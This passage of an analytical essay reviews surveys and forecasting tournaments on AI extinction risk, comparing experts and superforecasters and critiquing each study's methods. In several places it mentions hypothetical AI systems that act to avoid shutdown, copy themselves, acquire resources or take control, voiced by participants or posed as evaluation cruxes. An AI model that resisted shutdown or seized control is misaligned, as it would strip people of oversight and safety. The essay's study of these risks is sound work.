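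Field concludes that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. The evidence for that is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking catastrophic risks overstated was −0.23, so knowing the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Field's averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that they come from only seven people. The survey also measured concern by agreement with statements rather than probability estimates, so it cannot show how much people's estimates of risk differ with their knowledge.

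One comparison in Field's results counts against the idea that unfamiliarity with instrumental convergence separates the groups. Safety researchers agreed only slightly more than academics that drives towards self-preservation will emerge, averaging 3.71 and 3.35 on a five-point scale. They agreed much less that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 compared with 3.27 for academics. Many academics seem to accept something close to instrumental convergence without knowing the term, and still think the danger is exaggerated.

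Field's main results, like those of any cross-sectional survey, describe people at a single moment, so they cannot show whether reading the safety literature makes people more worried or worried people are more likely to read it. Suppose that 100 researchers in a field of 1,000 put the risk at 20%, the rest put it at 2%, and the worried 100 read the literature because they are worried. Now suppose instead that all 1,000 start at 2%, and 100 read the literature for a required course, which raises their estimates to 20%. In both cases, a survey taken afterwards would find well-read people at 20% and everyone else at 2%. Friendships could also produce this pattern, since someone whose friends work in AI safety may pick up both the vocabulary and the worry from them.

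Field's survey included an experiment that avoids this difficulty. Respondents read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to show that any text had an effect. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or roughly 22 per text. The experiment also tested only a few minutes of reading, which is a poor substitute for years in the field.

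Surveying the same people before and after they hear the arguments comes closer to testing whether the arguments change their estimates. Kestin and Soares matched responses from 89 members of their Harvard audience before and after an hour of talk, moderated conversation and questions. Of the 15 who had known a little about the subject, nine gave a higher probability afterwards and none gave a lower one, with an average rise of 12 percentage points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Hearing the arguments therefore seems able to raise newcomers' estimates, at least briefly. However, there was no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree.

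The answers given before the talk are good evidence of selection. The audience's median initial estimate was in the 40% to 60% band, and initial estimates did not correlate significantly with prior knowledge. People who chose to attend a talk on AI and extinction were already very worried, whether or not they had studied the subject.

It is less clear how specialists' estimates change after they join the field. In the survey by Carlier and colleagues, 69% said they had lowered their estimate for the scenario of a single hostile superintelligence since their first year in AI safety or governance. This suggests that more study does not always increase worry about the same danger. But the question assumed that a catastrophe had occurred, so respondents may have moved probability to other scenarios without becoming more optimistic overall. They were also relying on memory.

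The differences between employers are also hard to explain by knowledge. Researchers at MIRI and OpenAI have almost certainly heard much the same arguments, yet their median estimates in Bensinger's survey were 70% and 26% respectively. Only five respondents were from MIRI, so the exact figures mean little, but a gap that wide suggests that people choose employers who share their outlook, come to agree with their colleagues, or both.

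The survey of published researchers gives a rough idea of how much of the difference knowledge could explain. Its median was 9% among people who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines and 5% among those who had thought a little, a gap of 0.26 orders of magnitude. The gap between 5% and the summit's 25% is 0.70 orders of magnitude. Even if knowledge explained all of the smaller gap, it would account for less than two-fifths of the larger one. The rest would have to come from much deeper study than those researchers had done, from selection into the field and onto the guest list, or from differences in question and date.

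## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its follow-up

Unlike most of the surveys so far, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the same questions, in the same format, to superforecasters, AI experts and specialists in other dangers. It ran from June to October 2022, and participants could earn money for good forecasts and persuasive explanations. They made their last changes on 31 October, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

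### How the tournament worked

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered research on superforecasters, ran the tournament with colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute. In spring 2022, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, invited readers to express interest by answering questions about their views on existential risk. Two analysts independently sorted applicants by field, using their publications and work history. When the analysts disagreed, a third person decided after a group discussion. The institute found it hard to recruit experts and cautioned that those who signed up might not represent their fields.

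Besides the 89 superforecasters, the panel had 80 experts, of whom 32 specialised in AI, 15 in existential risk generally, 12 in biological threats, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate change. (The Forecasting Research Institute swaps the two totals in its summary of the AI results, but it also counts answers from 88 superforecasters, so that group must be the one with 89 members.) "Expert" was a broad category that included, according to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), well-published researchers at leading AI labs, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and generalists at think tanks. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the groups differed in their social ties as well as their skills.

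The tournament had 172 questions, of which 38 had known outcomes when the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed the questions in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and after that in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's arguments and made their last revisions. The institute awarded prizes for good written explanations.

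Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback is slow and good short-run proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Forecasts about 2100 cannot be checked in time to pay the forecasters, so the tournament used reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. The closer these predictions were to the others' actual forecasts, the higher the participants scored.

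Reciprocal scoring rewards participants for predicting other people's forecasts, so it gives them a reason to understand those who disagree with them but no direct reason to agree. For example, a participant might put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 10% and guess that the median superforecaster would say 0.5%. The median was 0.38%, so the participant would score well on that guess, and their own 10% estimate would not affect the score.

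### Estimates of AI risk

On every AI question, the AI experts gave a higher median than the superforecasters.

| Outcome | By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio | Gap in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 | 1.54 |
| AI catastrophe | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 6.8 | 0.84 |
| AI catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 | 0.75 |
| AI extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 | 2.30 |
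| AI extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 | 1.56 |
| AI extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 | 0.90 |

The AI experts' estimate of extinction risk is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but about eight times for 2100, so much of the disagreement is about when the danger comes. Taken at face value, the medians imply that the experts placed more than a third of the century's extinction risk before 2050, while the superforecasters placed only about a twelfth in that period.

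The near-term ratios are also based on extremely small probabilities. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, warned in an 80,000 Hours interview (*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*) that researchers do not yet know how to elicit forecasts of such improbable events properly. A superforecaster who wrote 0.0001% for 2030 and an expert who wrote 0.02% may both have meant little more than "practically impossible".

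Individual forecasts varied far more than the group medians did. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's data, presents the 163 forecasts of AI extinction by 2100 as annual risks. Excluding the seven answers of exactly zero, six of which came from superforecasters, the forecast at the 95th percentile was about 489,000 times the one at the 5th. Knowing someone's group would therefore have helped only modestly in guessing their answer.

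The gap between the medians is still unlikely to be an accident of small samples. For total extinction risk by 2100, the experts' median of 6% was six times the superforecasters' median of 1%. The 95% confidence intervals were narrower than that. One reader of the tournament report found that the upper end was twice the lower for superforecasters, and three times the lower for experts judging risks inside or outside their own field.

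Besides timing and means, the teams argued about why an AI system would try to kill everyone. Sceptics thought AI systems would have no ill intent, or might look for resources in space rather than on Earth. The more worried participants thought a system might act first to stop people from shutting it down, or might use up resources that people need to live. Some imagined AI systems fighting one another, with humanity as collateral damage. They also pointed out that an attempt to kill everyone might need to succeed only once.

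The superforecasters took AI risk seriously even though they gave it a low probability. Before and after the tournament, the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among various risks, how they would assign 100 new researchers, and how they would spend $50 billion if nobody were yet spending anything. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share every time, except that after the tournament the superforecasters gave nuclear risk more of the $50 billion. Their estimates for nuclear war help explain that choice. They put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, almost twice their estimate for an AI catastrophe, although they thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction.

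### Whether AI expertise raises the estimate

The table could suggest that knowing about AI makes people more worried about it. Several other results from the tournament count against that reading.

Nuclear experts were also much more pessimistic about their own subject than superforecasters were. Their median probability of nuclear extinction by 2100 was 0.55%, compared with the superforecasters' 0.074%. The ratio is 7.4, almost the same as the 7.9 for AI extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the groups as furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, but it measures the distance in percentage points rather than ratios. If knowledge of AI produced the gap on AI, something else would have to produce a similar gap on nuclear weapons.

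The institute also found that participants who gave high estimates for one danger, such as AI, tended to give high estimates for others, such as pathogens and nuclear war. Part of the difference between high and low estimates must therefore come from a general attitude to catastrophe or a general way of handling small probabilities.

Members of the public who answered the same questions gave a median estimate of 2% for AI extinction by 2100, much closer to the AI experts' 3% than to the superforecasters' 0.38%. Their answers deserve little weight as forecasts, since they changed enormously when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. But they show that people can answer a question in this format with 2% or 3% without knowing anything about AI.

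Two explanations remain. Superforecasters may give unusually low probabilities to any extreme event, perhaps because they have learned from years of practice on geopolitical questions that dramatic changes seldom happen when predicted. Alternatively, a tournament on existential risk may have attracted unusually worried experts from every field. The AI experts and nuclear experts had different training, but both had agreed to spend months discussing the subject, and about half of all the experts dropped out before the end.

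A comparison with published AI researchers makes the second explanation somewhat less likely for AI. Those researchers gave a median of 5% in the AI Impacts survey, while the tournament's experts gave 3%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the survey's covered disempowerment as well as extinction, but nothing suggests that the tournament's AI experts were much more worried than ordinary researchers in the field.

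### Participants with the best reciprocal scores

Superforecasters did better than experts at reciprocal scoring, and within both groups the people with higher scores gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters (16 people) and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts. These medians differ by a factor of 2.7, or 0.44 orders of magnitude, about half the gap between the full groups. For an AI catastrophe by 2100, the medians for the same top fifths were 1.82% and 3%.

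If people who are better at predicting others' forecasts are also better at predicting events, the lower estimates deserve more weight. The Forecasting Research Institute cites evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, but it is unclear whether this holds over decades.

The scores may also reflect something other than good judgement. Both groups predicted experts' answers about equally well, and the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters. They are a fairly small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another, so they may have known their colleagues' habits. The scoring could also favour low estimates directly, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. An AI expert who put the risk of extinction at 0.2% and assumed that superforecasters agreed would have come close to their median,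 while one who assumed the same at 20% would have been far off. Choosing the experts with the best scores would then favour those whose estimates were already close to the superforecasters', and that alone would narrow the gap.

The narrowing is also uneven, as might be expected with only five people in the top fifth of the AI experts. For extinction by 2050, the top scorers' medians were 0.002% and 0.08%, a ratio of 40, which is slightly larger than the ratio between the full groups' medians.

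### Assuming AGI by 2070

If superforecasters gave low estimates because they doubted that AGI would arrive soon, the gap should shrink once everyone assumes that it does. The institute tested this in a survey after the tournament. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world just as profoundly. It also asked about "transformative AI", defined by a year in which the world economy is more than 15% larger than in any earlier full year. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* puts the chance of transformative AI by 2070 at 3.8%, so this was an unlikely scenario to assume.

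| Assumption and date | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assumption, AI extinction by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| AGI by 2070, extinction by 2100 | 1% | 6% | 6.0 |
| AGI by 2070, extinction by 2200 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| Transformative AI by 2070, extinction by 2100 | 1% | 3% | 3.0 |
| Transformative AI by 2070, extinction by 2200 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

The figures in the top row differ from the main results because they cover only the 78 superforecasters and 21 AI experts who answered the later survey. The superforecasters' estimate for 2100 more than quadrupled when AGI was assumed, and the AI experts' estimate tripled.

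Much of this rise may come from the wording of the questions. Tournament participants estimated the probability of extinction caused by AI, whereas respondents to the later survey estimated the probability of human extinction with no cause specified. In the main tournament, the medians for extinction from any cause by 2100 were 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts of all kinds, the same figures as in the later survey under the AGI assumption. The two groups of respondents differed slightly, but because the figures match, there is little reason to attribute the increase to AGI.

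Under the AGI assumption, extending the horizon from 2100 to 2200 tripled the superforecasters' estimate but raised the experts' by only a sixth, which brought the two estimates within a factor of 2.3. In the main results, the ratio also fell as the horizon lengthened. The superforecasters seem to have expected a slower process, one that might end badly after 2100.

### Why so few participants changed their minds

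The tournament was meant to test persuasion as well as collect forecasts. Few people changed their minds through the discussion, even among the most active participants, and neither side shifted the other's views much.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if participants had sifted the evidence methodically and updated as probability theory requires. They find it less puzzling if participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions where they would not face an embarrassing result for decades. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones. The same people overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

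That evidence also fits other explanations. Someone who expects AI to be fairly harmless until it passes a certain level of ability, and very dangerous afterwards, would sincerely make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Worried people whose friends and colleagues share their views would probably overestimate how worried others are. Karger and colleagues' evidence also concerns the worried side, although the sceptics were just as hard to persuade.

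Agreement about the near future may have made persuasion harder. The people most and least worried about AI gave similar forecasts on 45 shorter-run indicators, and where they differed, the gap was often modest. For example, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Because the teams disagreed on few near-term predictions, they had little concrete evidence to settle their long-term disagreements.

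Several participants blamed the format. One said they had usefully changed their mind in conversation but perhaps never in a comment thread, and wished there had been calls to discuss the disagreements in depth. Another described a team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and hastily written notes. Feedback often took more than a week, they said, and by then the details of the original forecast had been forgotten. This participant had spent about 90 minutes on a single question about pandemics. A third suspected that strong team identities had made both sides stubborn, and thought that the high dropout among experts had contributed a little.

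Outside critics thought the sceptics had never heard the best case for concern. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggested that many participants, perhaps including some of the AI experts, were new to the arguments about extinction, and that a few months of discussion, shared with a dozen other topics, was too little time to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, a participant, noticed no one with substantial expertise in machine learning. McCluskey also admitted being unprepared to explain why AI was underhyped, after spending so much time among people who took that for granted.

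The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, also reviewed the tournament report, and its evaluators asked for further statistical measures and tests. According to an AI-generated comparison that The Unjournal posted, the later journal article did not adopt several of their major suggestions. More such tests could show how firmly the data rule out a modest shift in either group, but not whether calls, smaller teams or better-informed advocates would have produced a larger one.

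### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The institute's next study, an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, offered better conditions for persuasion. The institute chose 22 people, 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants, because they disagreed about AI, and the two sides worked together to find out why they disagreed. The group was small enough for moderators to steer the discussion and arrange conversations between individuals.

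The sceptics had all given AI extinction by 2100 less than a 1% chance in the tournament, and had impressed the researchers or other participants with their reasoning and willingness to cooperate. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. To find the concerned group, the institute started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk and paid for the project. It then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, and chose people whom it expected to give existential catastrophe more than a 10% chance. Several of them also had strong public records of accurate short-run forecasting. The two groups therefore differed more clearly in opinion than in expertise or forecasting skill.

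The project defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. A collapse counted if it began before 2100 and if, for at least a million years, either annual world output stayed below $1 trillion or the population stayed below one million.

The sceptics prepared by reading *Most Important Century*, Holden Karnofsky's series of essays making the case for taking advanced AI seriously, and most attended three sessions with AI risk experts from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-to-one call with someone from the other side, and between calls they debated on an online forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The institute paid for up to ten hours a week, and some people worked longer without pay.

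| Group | Starting median | Starting range | Final median | Final range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.0000001%–3% | 0.12% | 0.0001%–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 4%–65% | 20% | 2.4%–55% |

The ratio between the medians fell from 250 to 167. In orders of magnitude, the gap shrank from 2.40 to 2.22, or by about 7%, over two months of work. Little of this small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another had learned more about how often other species went extinct after humans arose, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to a takeover that people survive, and one gave no reason. Excluding one correction of a typing error, five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered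 them.

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding was probably not the main problem. At the end, each side listed the best arguments for both positions, and the lists largely matched. Both sides included the difficulty of killing everyone and the number of things that would have to go wrong first among the reasons for scepticism, and the speed of recent progress and the difficulty of alignment among the reasons for concern.

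A reader of the project's published summary noticed one mismatch between the lists. The concerned group's list began with the claim that human survival would require many things to go right, but the sceptics left this out when they summarised the concerned case. Each side thought that the other's expected future depended on a long chain of events. People tend to reach a low estimate if they start from survival and ask what could end it, and a high one if they start from the arrival of a more capable species and ask what could save humanity. Participants can repeat each other's arguments accurately without adopting the other side's starting point.

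The project is a fair reply to critics who blamed the original result on too little time or poor advocates. It is weaker evidence on whether superforecasters in general can be persuaded, because the institute chose these ones for their low estimates and clear reasoning. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* disagreed on this point. A superforecaster from the original tournament argued that if a case fails to persuade careful people after many hours, it is probably weak. Another reader replied that failing to convince people chosen for disagreeing is very different from failing to convince people chosen at random. A domain expert from the sceptical group accepted that the selection mattered but still thought the result informative, since thorough discussion might have exposed flaws in the sceptics' early reasoning and raised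 their estimates by a few points.

### What divided the two sides

Participants spent much of the project looking for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas and made quick forecasts on 33 of them. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers calculated what each person's estimate of catastrophe should be if the event did not happen.

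Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a good crux with a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance. If it happens, the participant's estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it does not, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The weighted average of the two is still 25%, as consistency requires:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

Learning the answer to a question like this would be worth at most a tenth as much as learning for certain whether AI causes a catastrophe. At least half of the participants in each group had a crux whose answer would be worth about that much.

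One of the best cruxes for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Sceptics would become more worried if testers found such abilities, because they trusted demonstrations more than theory, while concerned participants would become less worried if years passed without such a finding. On average, however, knowing the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

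Arithmetic partly explains why no near-term event could do much more. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because a 10% chance of believing 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power in harmful ways. Both groups gave little weight to near-term economic effects, a common topic in public debate, but a great deal to what their own peers would come to believe by 2030. People may be deferring to their circle, or treating a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign of important new evidence. Either way, the result suggests that the social networks a study recruits from can influence the estimates it collects.

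Longer horizons and broader outcomes made far more difference than any near-term crux.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned | Gap in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 2.22 |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 1.51 |
| AI causes at least one of several severe harms in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 0.12 |
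| AI outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% | 0.01 |

The groups agreed almost exactly that AI would surpass people at most valuable mental work this century, but disagreed about how quickly that would give AI power over the world. The median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people.

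The severe harms in the thousand-year question included extinction, the loss of half the population through misaligned AI, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. People the institute had selected because they disagreed by a factor of more than a hundred gave nearly the same answer to this question. Because it changed both the deadline and the outcome, it is unclear which change mattered more. The question about 60% of humanity dying changed only the outcome and narrowed the gap by about a third.

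The definition of catastrophe may also have hidden some disagreement. One reader with a high estimate of AI risk commented that the definition covered only about a quarter of the AI takeovers they expected. In many of the others, AI systems would seize control while the economy boomed and some people survived. The institute replied that it had consulted concerned experts, who thought the definition covered enough of the danger, but conceded that it had struggled to find a workable definition of a takeover.

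The groups behind these forecasts trusted different kinds of reasoning. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and doubted arguments that needed many theoretical steps. Concerned participants gave such arguments more weight and saw a closer precedent in the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. One commenter objected that this is a difference in worldview only if the concerned group reasons the same way about other subjects. If its members trust long arguments only about AI, they may be making an exception for a conclusion they already hold. The institute had no data on this, but listed it among the questions it would like to study.

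## Panels of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers

The tournament compared AI experts with superforecasters, but it had only about 30 AI experts and did not separate them by discipline. The Forecasting Research Institute has since built a larger panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which allows comparison by discipline. Roughly once a month since June 2025, the institute has put the same questions to computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the American public. All groups answer on the same scale within the same few weeks, so differences in question, scale or date cannot explain a gap between them.

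### Recruiting the panel

The first three monthly surveys, or "waves", included 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Murphy and colleagues wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult, and drew up a separate sampling frame for each kind of expert.

| Group | People in the sampling frame | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | Highly cited AI researchers of different ages, and authors of the top-rated papers at leading conferences | 76 |
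| Economists | Highly cited authors on AI and technology, members of a standing panel of prominent US economists, and people at economics conferences on AI | 68 |
| Industry staff | Contributors to leading AI models, and employees of AI companies that had raised a lot of money | 76 |
| Policy researchers | Research staff at institutions prominent in debates on AI | 119 |

The team also invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI, and let invitees recommend colleagues, which added 172 names. Most invitees did not take part. People with ties to effective altruism were over-represented among those who did, but reweighting the answers to correct for this barely changed the results.

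These sampling frames over-represent prominent people and people who already work on AI, so the panel's economists are a poor guide to what a typical labour or trade economist thinks about AI.

The group labels also mix discipline with employer. The team counted people it found through computer science papers as industry staff if they now worked at an AI company. The industry respondents with known publication records had a median of 9,100 citations, compared with 7,100 for the computer scientists. A comparison between those two groups is therefore largely a comparison of workplaces. The policy group covers a wide range of outlooks, from general think tanks such as Brookings and RAND to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI.

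Experts receive about $167 for each survey, and all participants can win prizes for accuracy. On a survey of five or six questions, the median expert spent 44 minutes and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes. Both groups spent much more time per question than the AI Impacts respondents had, but much less than the tournament allowed.

### Testing for differences between disciplines

Murphy and colleagues identified 68 forecasts from the first three waves in which a higher or lower number clearly meant more AI progress, such as the share of American work hours in which people will use generative AI. The four groups of experts form six pairs, so the team made 6 × 68 = 408 comparisons. For each one, they used a Mann-Whitney test, ranking both groups' answers together to test whether one group's answers ranked higher than chance would explain.

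Thirty-two of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) were significant at the 5% level, compared with about 20 expected by chance alone. Murphy and colleagues conclude that the four groups expect similar futures, which casts doubt on the common belief that economists are sceptical about AI progress and AI company staff are unusually optimistic.

An excess of 12 would be unlikely by chance if the comparisons were independent, but they overlap heavily. The same people answered every question, and many of the 68 forecasts are estimates of the same quantity for different years, or low, middle and high estimates for the same year. A single chance difference between two groups could therefore produce several significant results.

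The groups are also small. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports responses from 63 computer scientists, 57 industry staff, 60 economists and 97 policy researchers. With 60 people in each group, a single test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if a random member of one group would give a higher forecast than a random member of the other about 65% of the time. On average, a random expert expected faster progress than a random member of the public only about 58% of the time. If economists and computer scientists differed by that much, the same test would detect it only about a third of the time.

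One non-significant result therefore means little, but the 408 results are more informative together. If every pair of disciplines differed as much as experts and the public do, about a third of the comparisons should have been significant, but only one in 13 was. The disciplines probably differ less on average than experts and the public do, although they could still differ widely on a few questions.

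Superforecasters were statistically indistinguishable from the experts on 69% of the forecasts. They expected less progress on 26% and more on 4%. One of the larger gaps was on self-driving cars. The median expert expected them to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. This gap of 0.40 orders of magnitude is less than half the 2022 gap between superforecasters and AI experts on extinction. Superforecasters were more optimistic than the experts about medicine, expecting AI-discovered drugs to bring in 45% of the sales of recently approved drugs by 2040, compared with the experts' 25%.

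Experts disagreed more than these group comparisons might suggest. On the same question about drugs, a quarter of experts answered 50% or more and another quarter answered 10% or less. Knowing an expert's discipline would have helped little in guessing which quarter they were in.

### Progress and catastrophe

People who agree about AI progress can still disagree about its danger. The two sides in the institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration had almost the same expectations of AI's abilities by 2100, but their estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 100.

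How much answers differ also depends on the kind of question. LEAP participants see historical data for many questions, and people who start from the same figure tend to give similar answers, but there is no such figure for human extinction. Reasonable forecasts of AI's share of electricity use in 2030 may differ by a factor of three or four, while two people who both think a catastrophe is unlikely can easily give probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred.

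The 408 comparisons are therefore good evidence that people in the four disciplines expect similar capabilities and adoption over the next 15 years, but weak evidence about whether they would give similar probabilities of catastrophe.

### Superforecasters' expectations in 2026

By spring 2026 the superforecasters had moved closer to the experts. In the first wave, the institute asked participants how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. On its scale, level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 10 is a change as great as the rise of humans. The institute repeated the question in Wave 8, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times.

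The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, while the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap narrowed from 0.36 to 0.17 levels. The same people answered both times, so a change in membership cannot explain the narrowing.

On two other questions in Wave 8, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts did. They thought AI would be able to complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours by 2028, whereas experts said 2030 and the public 2037. Superforecasters also gave a slightly earlier date for AGI. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no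 more than five times the cost of human labour.

Participants first estimated the probability that, before 2100, most LEAP panelists would agree that such a system exists. The median was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. They then estimated when this would happen, assuming it happens before 2100. On that assumption, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

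The experts' date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, so it is not the date by which they think AGI is more likely than not. Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance this century, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, gives it only a 40% chance by 2050. Their overall chance would reach 50% when the conditional chance reached 62.5%, in the late 2050s if we interpolate between the experts' 2050 and 2065.

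Two months earlier, the AI safety leaders at the Summit on Existential Security had given 2033 as their median year for a 50% chance of AGI. Measured from 2026, LEAP's experts expected a wait roughly four times as long. The definitions differ, but LEAP's is in some ways easier to meet, since it leaves out physical work and allows the AI to cost more than a person. Requiring most panelists to agree could add some delay, but probably not two decades, so much of the gap must come from who was asked. LEAP's experts differ little by discipline on AI progress, so the gap probably has more to do with how the summit chose its guests than with their field of training.

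Superforecasters were still the most optimistic group. About 70% of them expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public.

### The dispute over the progress scenarios

Several LEAP questions use three scenarios for what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help. In the "moderate" scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take a person five days. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and does years' worth of research in months or days.

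In the first wave, the institute asked participants what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The original versions of both the report by Murphy and colleagues and the institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), described these figures as the chances of rapid and slow progress.

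Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think the candidate is almost certain to win.

The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025), worked out how far apart the two numbers could be. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The forecaster expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% to choose it mistakenly if it is not. The expected share of votes for "rapid" is then

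0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

LEAP scores such answers by their squared error, so forecasters do best on average by giving the expected share. This forecaster should answer 36% despite believing 23%. Probably few participants did this calculation. One superforecaster on the panel later said they had misread the question, and titotal suspects that many others gave their own probability of rapid progress. The 23% is therefore an average of answers to at least two different questions.

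The institute corrected the wording in both places but defended the format, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Nobody could then score a direct forecast of rapid progress, but the institute could still count panelists' votes. titotal accepted that scoring was useful and suggested asking for both numbers.

Bouchard also argued that the slow scenario describes too much progress to be the lowest option. Even forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site whose users tend to expect fast progress, did not expect a reliable household robot until 2032. Someone who expected AI to stall would still have had to choose "slow", and reading three ambitious scenarios might have raised everyone's expectations. A member of the LEAP team replied that participants understood "best match" to include anything below the slow scenario, and that some thought AI had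 already reached that scenario.

These problems affect comparisons between groups less than the figures themselves, because every group read the same text. The comparisons could still be misleading if some groups misread the question more often than others. The public's average for rapid progress was 26%, slightly above the experts' 23%, even though the public expected less progress than experts on most other questions. That reversal may be due more to a confusing question than to a real difference in outlook.

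### Forecasts of catastrophe and smaller harms

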